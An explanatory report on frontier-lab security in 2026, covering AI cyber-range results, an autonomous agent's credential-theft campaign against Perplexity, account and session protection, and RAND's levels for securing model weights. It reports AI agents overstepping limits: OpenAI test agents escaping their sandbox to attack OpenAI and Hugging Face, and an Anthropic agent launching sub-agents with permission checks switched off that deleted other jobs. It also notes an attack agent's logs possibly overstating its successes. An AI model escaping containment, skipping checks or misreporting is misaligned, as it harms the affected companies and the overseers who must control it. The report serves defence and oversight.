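The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to get from initial access to control of a company's network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

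In May, AISI raised Mythos's result from 3 of 10 attempts to 6 of 10, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a secondhand summary. With so few attempts, the increase could easily be chance.

AISI also estimates how quickly models are progressing to longer tasks, measured by the time a human expert would need. In December 2025, it put the doubling time for some cyber tasks at about eight months, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A later estimate, cited in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, was about five months. Task length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.3-fold at the second. Neither figure measures the chance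 of breaking into a real company, which also depends on how well the company defends itself.

The newest result, from 1 December 2026, is the most relevant to AI developers. AISI's Zero Energy range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. A model succeeded if it gained administrative control of the research network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* give the results for three OpenAI models.

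| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Astra's twelve successes in a row don't mean that it never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still do that about one time in twenty. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range, and that difference is too large to be luck.

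A setup error in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. They had no login credentials and still had to take over the research network, but their success only partly matches the step from an AI company's corporate systems to its restricted ones, which Hacktron did not attempt. AISI plans to test starting points inside and outside the network separately.

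The range also had no security team to investigate alerts or disconnect machines, only automatic protection software. AISI had switched off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons, and the models' usual safeguards were off too. AISI acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* that models on the earlier ranges were not penalised for setting off alarms. A real intruder who sets off alarms may lose access within the hour, and 15 hours gives a night shift plenty of time to notice one.

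Other omissions made the range harder to break into than a real company, since it had no employees to deceive and no clutter of old systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and says a human helper, better tools or a larger budget could improve the models' results.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks on their own.

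Haigh expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027, because they have trailed the best closed models by four to six months. That would put the ability beyond any developer's control, but the date is uncertain. AISI warned in an earlier study of downloadable models that the gap it measured didn't predict whether those models would repeat the latest jumps.

### The agent that went after Perplexity

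On 2 December 2026, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, disclosed that an autonomous agent had spent about two weeks trying to steal the company's cloud credentials. The attacker wanted to use two of the newest frontier models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives Amazon's cloud customers access to models from several developers. A thief with the right credential could use the models at the victim's expense but not copy their weights.

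The attacker opened the first accounts between 24 and 28 October and initially probed quietly, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). On 2 November the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It switched accounts whenever Perplexity's limits slowed one down, using more than 40 accounts and about 290 intermediary internet addresses in all. Perplexity's agent platform detected the pattern that day and alerted the security team.

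By then the company's ordinary access checks were refusing the requests. The agent guessed the names of more than 3,300 files that might hold secrets, and Amazon's logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups. Perplexity's servers fetch web pages for its search engine, so the agent also tried to make them fetch internal addresses that hand out cloud credentials. It disguised these addresses in several ways, including with a web address that looked harmless when checked but pointed inside the network afterwards. That trick failed because Perplexity's software checks the destination at the moment it connects.

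The attacker had also left their own server open, and Perplexity found more than 10,000 files there that anyone could browse. The files showed that the agent ran on Cairn, a free tool similar to ARTEX. In one campaign, after a single instruction, it set itself 276 tasks over 19.5 hours. An ordinary scanning program would have worked through its list and stopped, but the agent later went back for new ideas to 19 of the 37 lines of attack it had declared dead ends, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026).

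The agent got much further at two other companies, which Perplexity warned but did not name. At one, it found a customer's token that someone had deleted from the code but not from its history. The token still worked and led to temporary Amazon credentials, but these had no permission to use Bedrock. At the other, it got in through an exposed control page on a demonstration system and spent 15 hours collecting passwords and other secrets. NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026) reports that the agent didn't get access to the models in any of the three campaigns. An attacker could still use the secrets it collected for something else.

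Nearly all of this comes from Perplexity, which sells the agent platform that raised the alarm. Perplexity acknowledges that the server was probably part of a larger operation and that the agent's notes may exaggerate its successes.

Perplexity doesn't know what the attacker wanted the models for, but stolen access has an established market. In 2024 researchers at Permiso Security leaked an Amazon key to see who would take it. Within minutes someone was using it to run a sexual chatbot service, which made over 75,000 successful requests in two days, according to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024). In autumn 2026 Amazon found attackers using stolen keys to pay for AI that searched for more keys, The Vanguard USA reports. AI companies and their customers hold many such keys, so they are natural targets.

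### When the intruder is the lab's own model

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment, attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve their test tasks, and that the incident did not affect its customers' data. An agent under test already runs on the lab's machines, so it doesn't have to get past the login pages that outsiders face. In late June OpenAI's staff had traced an alert to the tests but advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI concluded that prevention, detection and damage control must each be strong and work independently, so that if one fails, the others still work.

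### What the alarm leaves out

Companies that sell security, including Hacktron and Cathedral, benefit from alarm. When Anthropic reported an AI-run spying campaign in November 2025, CrowdStrike responded with *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* (2025), published under the label "Agentic SOC", its term for security teams assisted by AI agents. CISA and the NCSC, which sell nothing, make more modest claims.

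Defenders can use the same models, and unlike attackers, they can study their own code and systems openly. In one AISI experiment, a model found, for less than £150, a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. But defenders have to repair every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Human decisions also slow the defence down. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take an important system offline can take an hour.

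The best argument against alarm is that many of these attacks relied on old weaknesses. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* says the techniques in the Hugging Face incident were not new, although the agents did find some previously unknown flaws. The two companies that fared worse than Perplexity had left a working token in old code and a control page open to the internet. Cancelling old tokens and shutting down unused systems protects a company against both human attackers and AI agents.

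That argument is weaker if agents can routinely find new routes. On Zero Energy, the Astra models designed their own experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. A company can't remove a weakness that nobody has discovered yet, but least privilege can still limit the damage, much as the missing Bedrock permission stopped the agent with the stolen Amazon credentials.

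## How are staff and executive accounts protected?

Labs use a strong login check to try to keep intruders out of staff accounts. But an intruder who steals a session token can skip that check, and the damage depends on how long the token works and what the account can access. Login is easier to protect well than sessions or account permissions, but the intruders who got furthest into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 bypassed it.

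### Passwords, codes and passkeys

A code sent by text message is the weakest of the common second proofs, because a SIM swap defeats it. An authenticator app avoids the phone network. The app and the site each calculate a short code from a shared secret and the current time, and the code usually changes every 30 seconds. A fake login page can still relay the code to the real site before it expires.

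The table shows whether an attacker gets in, assuming the site offers no easier way to log in or reset the account.

| Login method | Attacker has a leaked password | Attacker also controls the phone number | User logs in on a fake page that relays everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password only | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in |
| Password and text code | Kept out | Gets in | Gets in |
| Password and app code | Kept out | Kept out | Gets in |
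| Passkey | Kept out | Kept out | Kept out |

A passkey is a cryptographic login credential that works only on the genuine site. Dana, the imaginary OpenAI engineer, might use one for her work login.

1. When she sets it up, her device creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and files it under the site's address. The site gets the public key, which can check signatures but not make them.
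2. When she logs in, the site sends her browser a new random number.
3. The browser looks at the address of the page she is on and asks the device for a passkey filed under that address. Dana approves with a fingerprint or a PIN.
4. The device uses the private key to sign the random number together with data that identifies the site.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the number and the address are the right ones.

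On a fake page, the login fails at the third step. Dana may overlook a one-letter difference in the address, but the browser compares every letter and finds no passkey for the fake one. The fake page can pass her browser a random number from the real site, but the browser still checks the address of the page she is on. Dana has typed nothing that a thief could reuse. Someone who steals the site's database gets only public keys, which can't log anyone in.

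A fake login page can claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for a password and a code instead. If the real site accepts those too, the attacker can log in without the passkey. An attacker can also get around the passkey if the help desk resets logins for anyone with a convincing story. A company therefore has to remove these weaker ways of getting in as well as add passkeys.

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes an optional mode for customers' ChatGPT and Codex accounts that requires a passkey or physical security key instead of a password and turns off account recovery by email or text message. If a user loses every key and backup, OpenAI's support staff can't restore the account.

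The setting is mandatory for some users. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers its more permissive models through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual members to switch the setting on if they used the most capable of these models. When it introduced the setting, OpenAI let organisations in the programme instead attest that their single sign-on resists phishing. From 1 September, it also required individual members to have a hardware-backed passkey, and those without one went back to ordinary models, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Many passkeys are software that a user's Apple or Google account copies between devices, so a thief who takes over that account may get the passkey too, whereas a hardware key never releases the private key.

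These rules are for customers, and the labs have published less about how they protect their own staff's accounts. Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3, its security standard for stronger models, lists hardware keys, single sign-on and session time limits among the company's access controls. Its February 2026 risk report adds that the keys are bound to specific domains, which stops them from working on a fake login page. The clearest statement about OpenAI comes from Yubico, which sells hardware keys. *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* says customers can now copy the "identical security posture" that OpenAI uses for its own infrastructure and employees. That may well be true, but it is advertising, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention staff logins.

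### How thieves skip the login

A passkey protects only the login. Malware called an infostealer copies saved passwords and session tokens from an infected computer. A thief who loads a copied token into another browser can get into the account without the passkey.

In late August 2026 Anthropic emailed Claude users whose sessions had been hijacked this way. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026) reports that the company had identified six kinds of malware, five on Windows and one on a small number of Macs. They were general-purpose programs that collected other data besides Claude sessions. One victim traced the infection to a pirated game from a Russian underground forum. Anthropic said it had no reason to believe the malware was related to Claude.

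The thieves used up victims' usage allowances and made unauthorised charges. Anthropic signed the users out, which cancelled the stolen tokens, then removed their saved payment cards and refunded the charges. But Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* explains that any malware still on the computer can copy the new token created at the next login. Anthropic therefore told victims to remove the malware before changing any passwords.

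Clubic's *Sur Telegram, des logs d'infostealers exposent des sessions d'IA* describes a free 7-gigabyte sample of stolen data that someone shared on Telegram on 2 August to attract paying subscribers. It held data from 5,871 infected computers. Okta, a company that sells login software, found 561 Anthropic tokens in it, from 404 machines. Nobody has shown that this sample was used in the August thefts, and it was one batch among many, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many Claude users lost sessions.

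These victims were customers, but an infostealer can copy an employee's tokens just as easily. One computer in Okta's sample, in Israel, belonged to someone who had downloaded a copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV that contained malware. The stolen data included ChatGPT sessions from a third Chrome profile. An employee who uses a separate browser profile for work on a home computer is therefore still at risk if a family member installs such a game. The people who run infostealers may have no interest in AI companies, but anyone who buys the data can search it for a lab's name.

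Short-lived tokens reduce the damage from theft. About 70% of the 561 Anthropic tokens had expired by the day the sample appeared, leaving 164 that hadn't. If a token lasts 30 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, it will have 15 days left on average. If it lasts an hour, it will have 30 minutes left, which is little use to someone who buys stolen data in bulk. OpenAI's optional setting shortens sessions, though the announcement doesn't specify the length. Anthropic says it makes users of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. Hourly logins would annoy most staff, so it makes sense to start with the accounts that can do the most harm. Hourly logins are also weaker protection against AI agents, which can do a lot in half an hour.

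A device-bound token ties a login session to one computer. At login, the browser creates a key pair, ideally in a security chip that doesn't release the private key, and gives the site the public key. The site then issues cookies that last only a few minutes, and the browser has to sign a new random number with the private key to renew them. A thief who copies a cookie to another computer can't renew it. Malware on the victim's computer can still act through the browser, but the thief then has to keep using that computer, where security software might detect the malware.

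Anthropic says its systems reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even when the credentials are valid. The company's stated goal is to make stolen tokens useless "from an attacker's own infrastructure". An attacker would first need access to an approved network.

### Limiting what an account can reach

Hacktron copied its tokens from the forum's server, so scanning employees' laptops for malware would have found nothing. Tying the tokens to a device might not have helped either, since Hacktron controlled the machine that held them. The useful defence was to limit what the tokens could open. OpenAI has since done that for forum tokens, the only ones its statement to CBS News covers. Any company with single sign-on can test for the same fault by presenting a token meant for one service to its other services. The test takes little effort, but someone has to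 repeat it whenever the company adds a service.

API keys need the same limits. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report of the same name. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. They had access to that model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and says they got no weights or customer data. A key limited to the models needed for the labelling work would have given them much less access.

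Companies can also control which outside apps staff connect to their work accounts. Without such a rule, an attacker can publish a calendar tool that looks helpful and ask employees for permission to read their email. A passkey doesn't prevent this, because the employee grants permission on the genuine site after a genuine login. If each app needs approval first, an administrator whose job is to question such requests at least reviews it, and can refuse permissions the app doesn't need. Approval helps much less when a legitimate supplier has a flaw, as in the Cathedral case, because a careful administrator might well have approved that software. Companies therefore also need to review old approvals and cancel those that nobody uses.

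Administrators' accounts need extra protection because they can change everyone else's. Companies usually give each administrator two accounts, an ordinary one for email and browsing and a powerful one for administrative work only, so that a malicious attachment reaches only the ordinary account. If the administrator uses both on the same laptop, though, malware there can reach the powerful account when the administrator logs in to it, so careful companies provide a separate machine for administrative work. A company can also grant administrative powers for a few hours on request instead of permanently.

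Managed devices are computers that the company configures and monitors. Anthropic says that only approved managed devices can log in to systems containing model weights, and that employees' devices run only software it has approved in advance. The software rule would have stopped an employee from installing the pirated game on a work laptop. In its 2025 report, Anthropic claimed only that this rule, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". A poisoned package, for instance, can run inside an approved programming tool. Software engineers also need exceptions, and each exception weakens the rule.

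All these limits now have to cover AI agents that work with an employee's permissions. The blogger's summary describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover these agents, and the company found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

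### Executives' social media accounts

An account on X has the same weak points, but the lab's single sign-on and monitoring don't normally cover it. The company can still decide who holds the password to its own accounts. If several people in the press office share a password, they also have to share the second login factor, and may send each other codes in chat. Anyone who had the password and leaves the company still knows it until someone changes it.

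X lets an account's owner give other users permission to post without giving them the password. A hijacker who takes over a press officer's account can still post false messages from the company's account, but can't change its password or lock the company out, and the owner can withdraw the permission in moments. A token fraud can succeed within a few minutes, so each person with permission to post needs a strong login too.

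A hardware key also protects an X account against fake login pages, but account recovery has to be secured as carefully as the login. If X sends password resets to an old personal mailbox, anyone who gets into that mailbox can start taking over the account. If it sends them to a phone number, a SIM swap may be enough. It is safer for the company to use a recovery address that it uses for nothing else, protect that address with its own hardware key, and keep phone numbers off the account where X allows that.

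Executives' personal accounts are harder for a lab to protect. The lab can supply hardware keys and help with the settings, but it can't manage a private account as it manages a work laptop, and many executives wouldn't want it to. It can at least announce important news first on its own website, so that a surprising post on a personal account looks suspicious.

In *The Defender's Window*, a post from August 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman describes asking ChatGPT to check the security of his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes. One was that he had not set up his domain to prevent attackers from forging emails from him. Someone could have used such an email to ask an OpenAI employee for a password reset or an introduction. Brockman says many of the other problems probably weren't exploitable on their own. ChatGPT spent about an hour on repairs and began introducing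 the missing email protection. A company could check this email setting for all its executives in an afternoon.

Anthropic's published controls cover its own systems, and OpenAI's optional setting covers ChatGPT and Codex. Neither shows whether the companies have changed how they run their X accounts since the hijackings of 2023 and 2024.

### What the labs changed in 2026

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April, before that summer's incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company says the effort reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold model weights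 or customer data, but it doesn't give the number before or after.

Inc. Russia reports that, according to Brockman, OpenAI temporarily moved a quarter of its product engineers to security after the Hugging Face attack and Hacktron's break-in. He says they found and fixed a number of serious problems. OpenAI doesn't give the number of people it moved, as Anthropic does, so we can't tell which company moved more. Neither company's figure shows how much of the work went into staff accounts. A product engineer may also need weeks to become useful on an unfamiliar security problem.

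According to Brockman's post, OpenAI's models search its systems for accounts with too many permissions and for places where one system trusts another by accident. The forum tokens that opened ChatGPT look like an example of accidental trust, and outsiders found them. Models also sort almost all security alerts before a person sees them, and OpenAI is connecting some alerts to limited automatic responses. These responses could help against stolen sessions, because software can cancel a token within seconds of an alert. They could also log out an engineer who is only travelling, but that is a minor inconvenience if logging back in is easy.

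Cathedral's break-in raises some doubt about Anthropic's effort, because Cathedral reported its findings months after most teams had met their criteria. But the improvements Anthropic had listed mostly concern computing clusters and access to weights and customer data. They may have worked as intended without protecting the business software that Cathedral got in through.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's August risk report lists ten controls on access to weights, including hardware keys and hourly logins, but the company redacted its caveats on six of them and didn't identify which six, according to the blogger's summary. The redactions can be justified because a list of exceptions would help attackers, but they also prevent readers from telling whether the hardware-key rule has an important exception. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses"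 among its remaining tasks, so some existed then.

Outside auditors have seen more than the public has. Anthropic holds several security certificates that required audits, and it says an earlier outside review of its ASL-3 controls led to important suggestions. The public can't learn from a certificate how many employees can still log in with a weaker method, or how quickly the company cancels a stolen token. Labs could publish those two figures without helping attackers much, and an auditor could confirm them.

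## How are model weights protected against theft?

Login checks and account limits can't stop every intruder or insider, so a lab also needs controls on the weights themselves. The usual scale for rating such controls comes from RAND's study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024).

### Five attackers and five levels

The study sorts attackers by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. Each security level describes a system that would probably stop one class of attacker and every weaker class. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

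| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Staff use the weights but can't read the files |
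| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network |

Nevo and colleagues put insiders in the same class as criminal groups because defending against either takes about the same investment, even though a disgruntled employee doesn't have a ten-person team or a million dollars. A company at SL2 can therefore have good security by ordinary standards and still be vulnerable to theft by its own staff.

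The most capable states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. Whether a lab needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends partly on how badly some government wants its model, which the lab can't observe. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the other levels, saying only that one could "plausibly" claim such a system would stop most top-priority operations.

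RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could do much to hinder a state's top-priority operation. The upper levels are informed judgments that nobody has tested against a real state, and RAND doesn't offer the levels as a certification. In an undated talk, *Security*, the leader of a group working on SL5 estimated that most labs were around SL2 or SL3.

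### The routes to the weights

The study's 38 attack routes fall into nine groups. The experts scored each route's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker. The table gives one example from each group.

| Group | Example | Amateur | Criminal group or insider | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a flaw nobody has reported | 1 | 4 | 5 |
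| Misusing logins | Deceiving an employee | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Breaking the access system | Exploiting a flaw in its code | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Going round the main defences | Finding a less protected copy | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Attacking AI systems | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching isolated data | Getting into a disconnected network | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 4 |
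| Suppliers | Compromising a service the lab uses | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Recruiting people | Bribery | 1 | 4 | 5 |

These scores assume an average technology company with SL1 defences, so they aren't the odds of stealing weights from OpenAI or Google. Most experts scored fewer than half of the routes. The scores also date from 2024, and AI agents can now find software flaws cheaply, so the scores for amateurs may be too low.

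At least nine routes score 1 for every attacker short of a state. They include training an agent to get hired by the lab and reading the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. A security team that has only dealt with criminals may never have considered these. Extra effort on one group of routes doesn't make up for neglecting another, since a lab with perfect login checks can still lose a model to a bribed engineer.

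### Why a model is harder to guard than a signing key

Companies already know how to protect some very valuable secrets, such as the private keys software makers use to sign updates so that customers' computers can recognise the updates as genuine. A signing key is small, and the company can keep it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that takes in data and returns a signature. The key never leaves the device, and a thief cannot learn anything useful about it from a signature.

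A model doesn't fit in such a device. Its weights take up a terabyte or more, and they have to be in the fast memory of the chips that run the model. If a chip holds 200 gigabytes, a one-terabyte model needs at least five chips per copy, and 10,000 chips could hold 2,000 copies. The chips use the weights all day to answer customers, and researchers keep examining and changing the weights. Every answer also reveals a little about the model, and a competitor can train a new model on a large number of answers. RAND counts this among its 38 routes to theft, even though the thief never touches the files.

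Nevo and colleagues recommend developing something like a hardware security module for AI, which would accept questions and return answers but never release the weights. Until such hardware exists, labs have to combine several weaker controls. The size of the weights helps defenders, because a terabyte takes much longer to copy than a signing key and the transfer is easier to notice.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

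At SL2, researchers may still copy the weights between company servers, provided every copy has the required protection. At SL3, the lab keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and nobody can freely make another copy. Limiting copies matters because a thief needs only one and can target the least protected. If a researcher copies a model to a test server for the weekend and forgets to delete it, a thief may be able to steal the weights from that server, however well the other copies are protected.

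RAND also suggests limiting how many people can access the weights at SL3. At most 100 could run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. The experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some thought weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

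Narrow interfaces that keep the files hidden can ease this conflict, but a lab has to design them carefully. Even a function that returns only one weight per call could leak the whole model, because a program can call it a trillion times. Popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work give the user full access to the weights, so a lab that adopts the SL3 rules has to replace or adapt them. This burdens research, including safety research.

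Labs sometimes have a legitimate reason to copy model weights, such as opening a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of security. It also recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code.

Such approval fails if someone can bypass it. Some code systems have an emergency option that lets one person force a change through, and an administrator may be able to open the files without using the approval software. People can also approve requests out of habit. If Dana, the imaginary OpenAI engineer, gets 30 requests a day from colleagues she trusts, she probably won't examine each one closely. Careful checking is more likely when requests are rare.

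### Encryption in storage and in use

Someone who steals an encrypted disk cannot read the weights on it without the key, so SL2 requires the lab to keep its keys in a separate management system. Encryption also protects the weights as they move between data centres.

Encryption doesn't normally protect weights while a model is running. Chips can't do the calculations on encrypted data at a practical speed, so a server normally decrypts the weights first. Anyone who controls the server while the weights are decrypted, whether an intruder or a cloud provider's administrator, may be able to copy them from its memory.

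Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The chip sets aside a protected area whose contents the machine's operator can't read. It works roughly like this:

1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software that will run in the protected area.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret that its manufacturer built in, and sends it to the lab's key server.
3. The key server checks that the chip is genuine and that the lab has approved this exact software.
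4. If both checks succeed, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area. The rest of the machine sees only encrypted data.

An intruder who changes the software also changes its fingerprint and doesn't get the key. RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts that this protection was the right next step, although in mid-2024 they considered the technology for AI chips too immature for everyday use. AI chips have improved since, but some still depend on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and manufacturers generally don't promise that it will stop someone with physical access to the chip. The protection also fails if the lab has approved a program with a flaw that reveals the weights, because the key server will still give that program the key.

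### Approved software and locked rooms

A lab can reduce the risk of theft by allowing very little software near the weights. Under RAND's SL3 measures, any program with access to the weights should be simple and use as little outside code as possible. The security team also keeps a protected reference copy of all software relevant to the weights and frequently compares the running machines with it. The lab needs to correct any difference, whether it came from an intruder or an innocent mistake.

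These checks show that a program is the one the lab approved, but the approved version may itself be harmful. The poisoned package for Codex users, for example, came from its usual source and worked as expected. Frequent changes also make review harder. A server that answers customers can run the same program for weeks, while a researcher may write a new one every hour, so a strict list of approved programs suits customer-facing servers far better than research.

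Physical security has to cover everyone who can touch the machines. At SL3, RAND recommends at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the servers. Guards should search for intruders often, for example every hour, and for unauthorised devices about once a month. At SL4, nobody may bring a device near the machines, and technicians remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts and may fill USB ports with glue. These precautions matter because a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

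Chips fail, however, and each replacement brings a person and new equipment into the room. Many labs also rent computing from cloud companies, whose staff and other customers may share the building. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't meet the SL4 storage rules, so a lab would need a special arrangement with its provider or its own building.

### How long would it take to copy a model?

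An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. A model with one trillion weights (also called parameters), each stored in one byte, takes up 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes, and few security teams could notice the theft, understand it and cut the connection in that time. A limit of 100 megabits per second would extend the theft to about 22 hours, and a limit of 1 megabit per second would extend it to about 93 days.

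A thief can shorten these times by taking less data. Models often still work fairly well with each weight rounded to four bits, which halves the size in this example. Many large models also consist of partly separate sections, called experts, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The last row of the table uses RAND's example of an SL4 limit, which restricts outgoing data to 5% of the weights' size per year.

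| Outgoing speed | Full copy | Four-bit copy | A quarter of the four-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 5% a year (about 13 kilobits a second) | 20 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |

For this reason, RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory. A limit of 1 megabit per second, which seems to give the lab three months, may then give it only nine days. That is still much better than 13 minutes, but the limit only delays the theft, so the lab has to find the intruder in that time.

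The lab has to cap the total rate across all outgoing connections, because ten links at 1 megabit per second each would cut the 93 days to nine. User accounts also add up. In one of RAND's examples, approved researchers may each take out 1 gigabyte a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need more than 40 years to remove the 500 gigabytes of the four-bit copy, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months. In the same passage, RAND also suggests capping the combined output at 1% of the weights a year. For a one-terabyte model, the 50 quotas together would greatly exceed that cap, so a lab that copied the example would have to choose the stricter limit.

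An intruder who takes over a server can change any software that limits how fast data leaves it, so at SL4 the limit has to be in hardware, for example a cable that can't carry more data. The limit also slows the lab's own transfers. At 1 megabit a second, sending a new model from the training site to another data centre would take three months. The lab will therefore want a faster route for approved copies, which a thief will also want to use.

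The network limit does not apply to data on a stolen disk. Someone who takes an hour to carry a one-terabyte drive out of the building moves data at more than 2 gigabits a second. The limit is only useful if the locks, searches and encryption also work.

Limiting outbound data doesn't protect training methods either. A one-page description of a method takes up about 3,000 bytes and could be sent out in about two seconds even under the 5% limit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have adapted the RAND scale to cover such knowledge. Their version has 44 attack routes and five levels.

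The hardest problem with limiting outgoing data is that the model's answers also have to be sent out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of a one-terabyte model that sends out about 1,000 gigabytes a day. The 5% limit would allow it 50 gigabytes a year, over 7,000 times less than it sends in that time. A lab could apply the limit to a research copy but not to a popular chatbot. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and hardly disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it.

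### Catching weights hidden in ordinary answers

A lab that can't tightly limit how much text its models output can check that text for hidden weight data. An intruder who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in text that looks normal to the customer. Filters for long strings of numbers or odd wording catch only clumsy attempts.

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking how the server produced the text. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every candidate is, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed should therefore get almost the same answer. The lab keeps the seed and repeats the calculation on a separate, trusted machine. If the server has altered its choices to carry hidden data, some of them won't match the trusted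 machine's.

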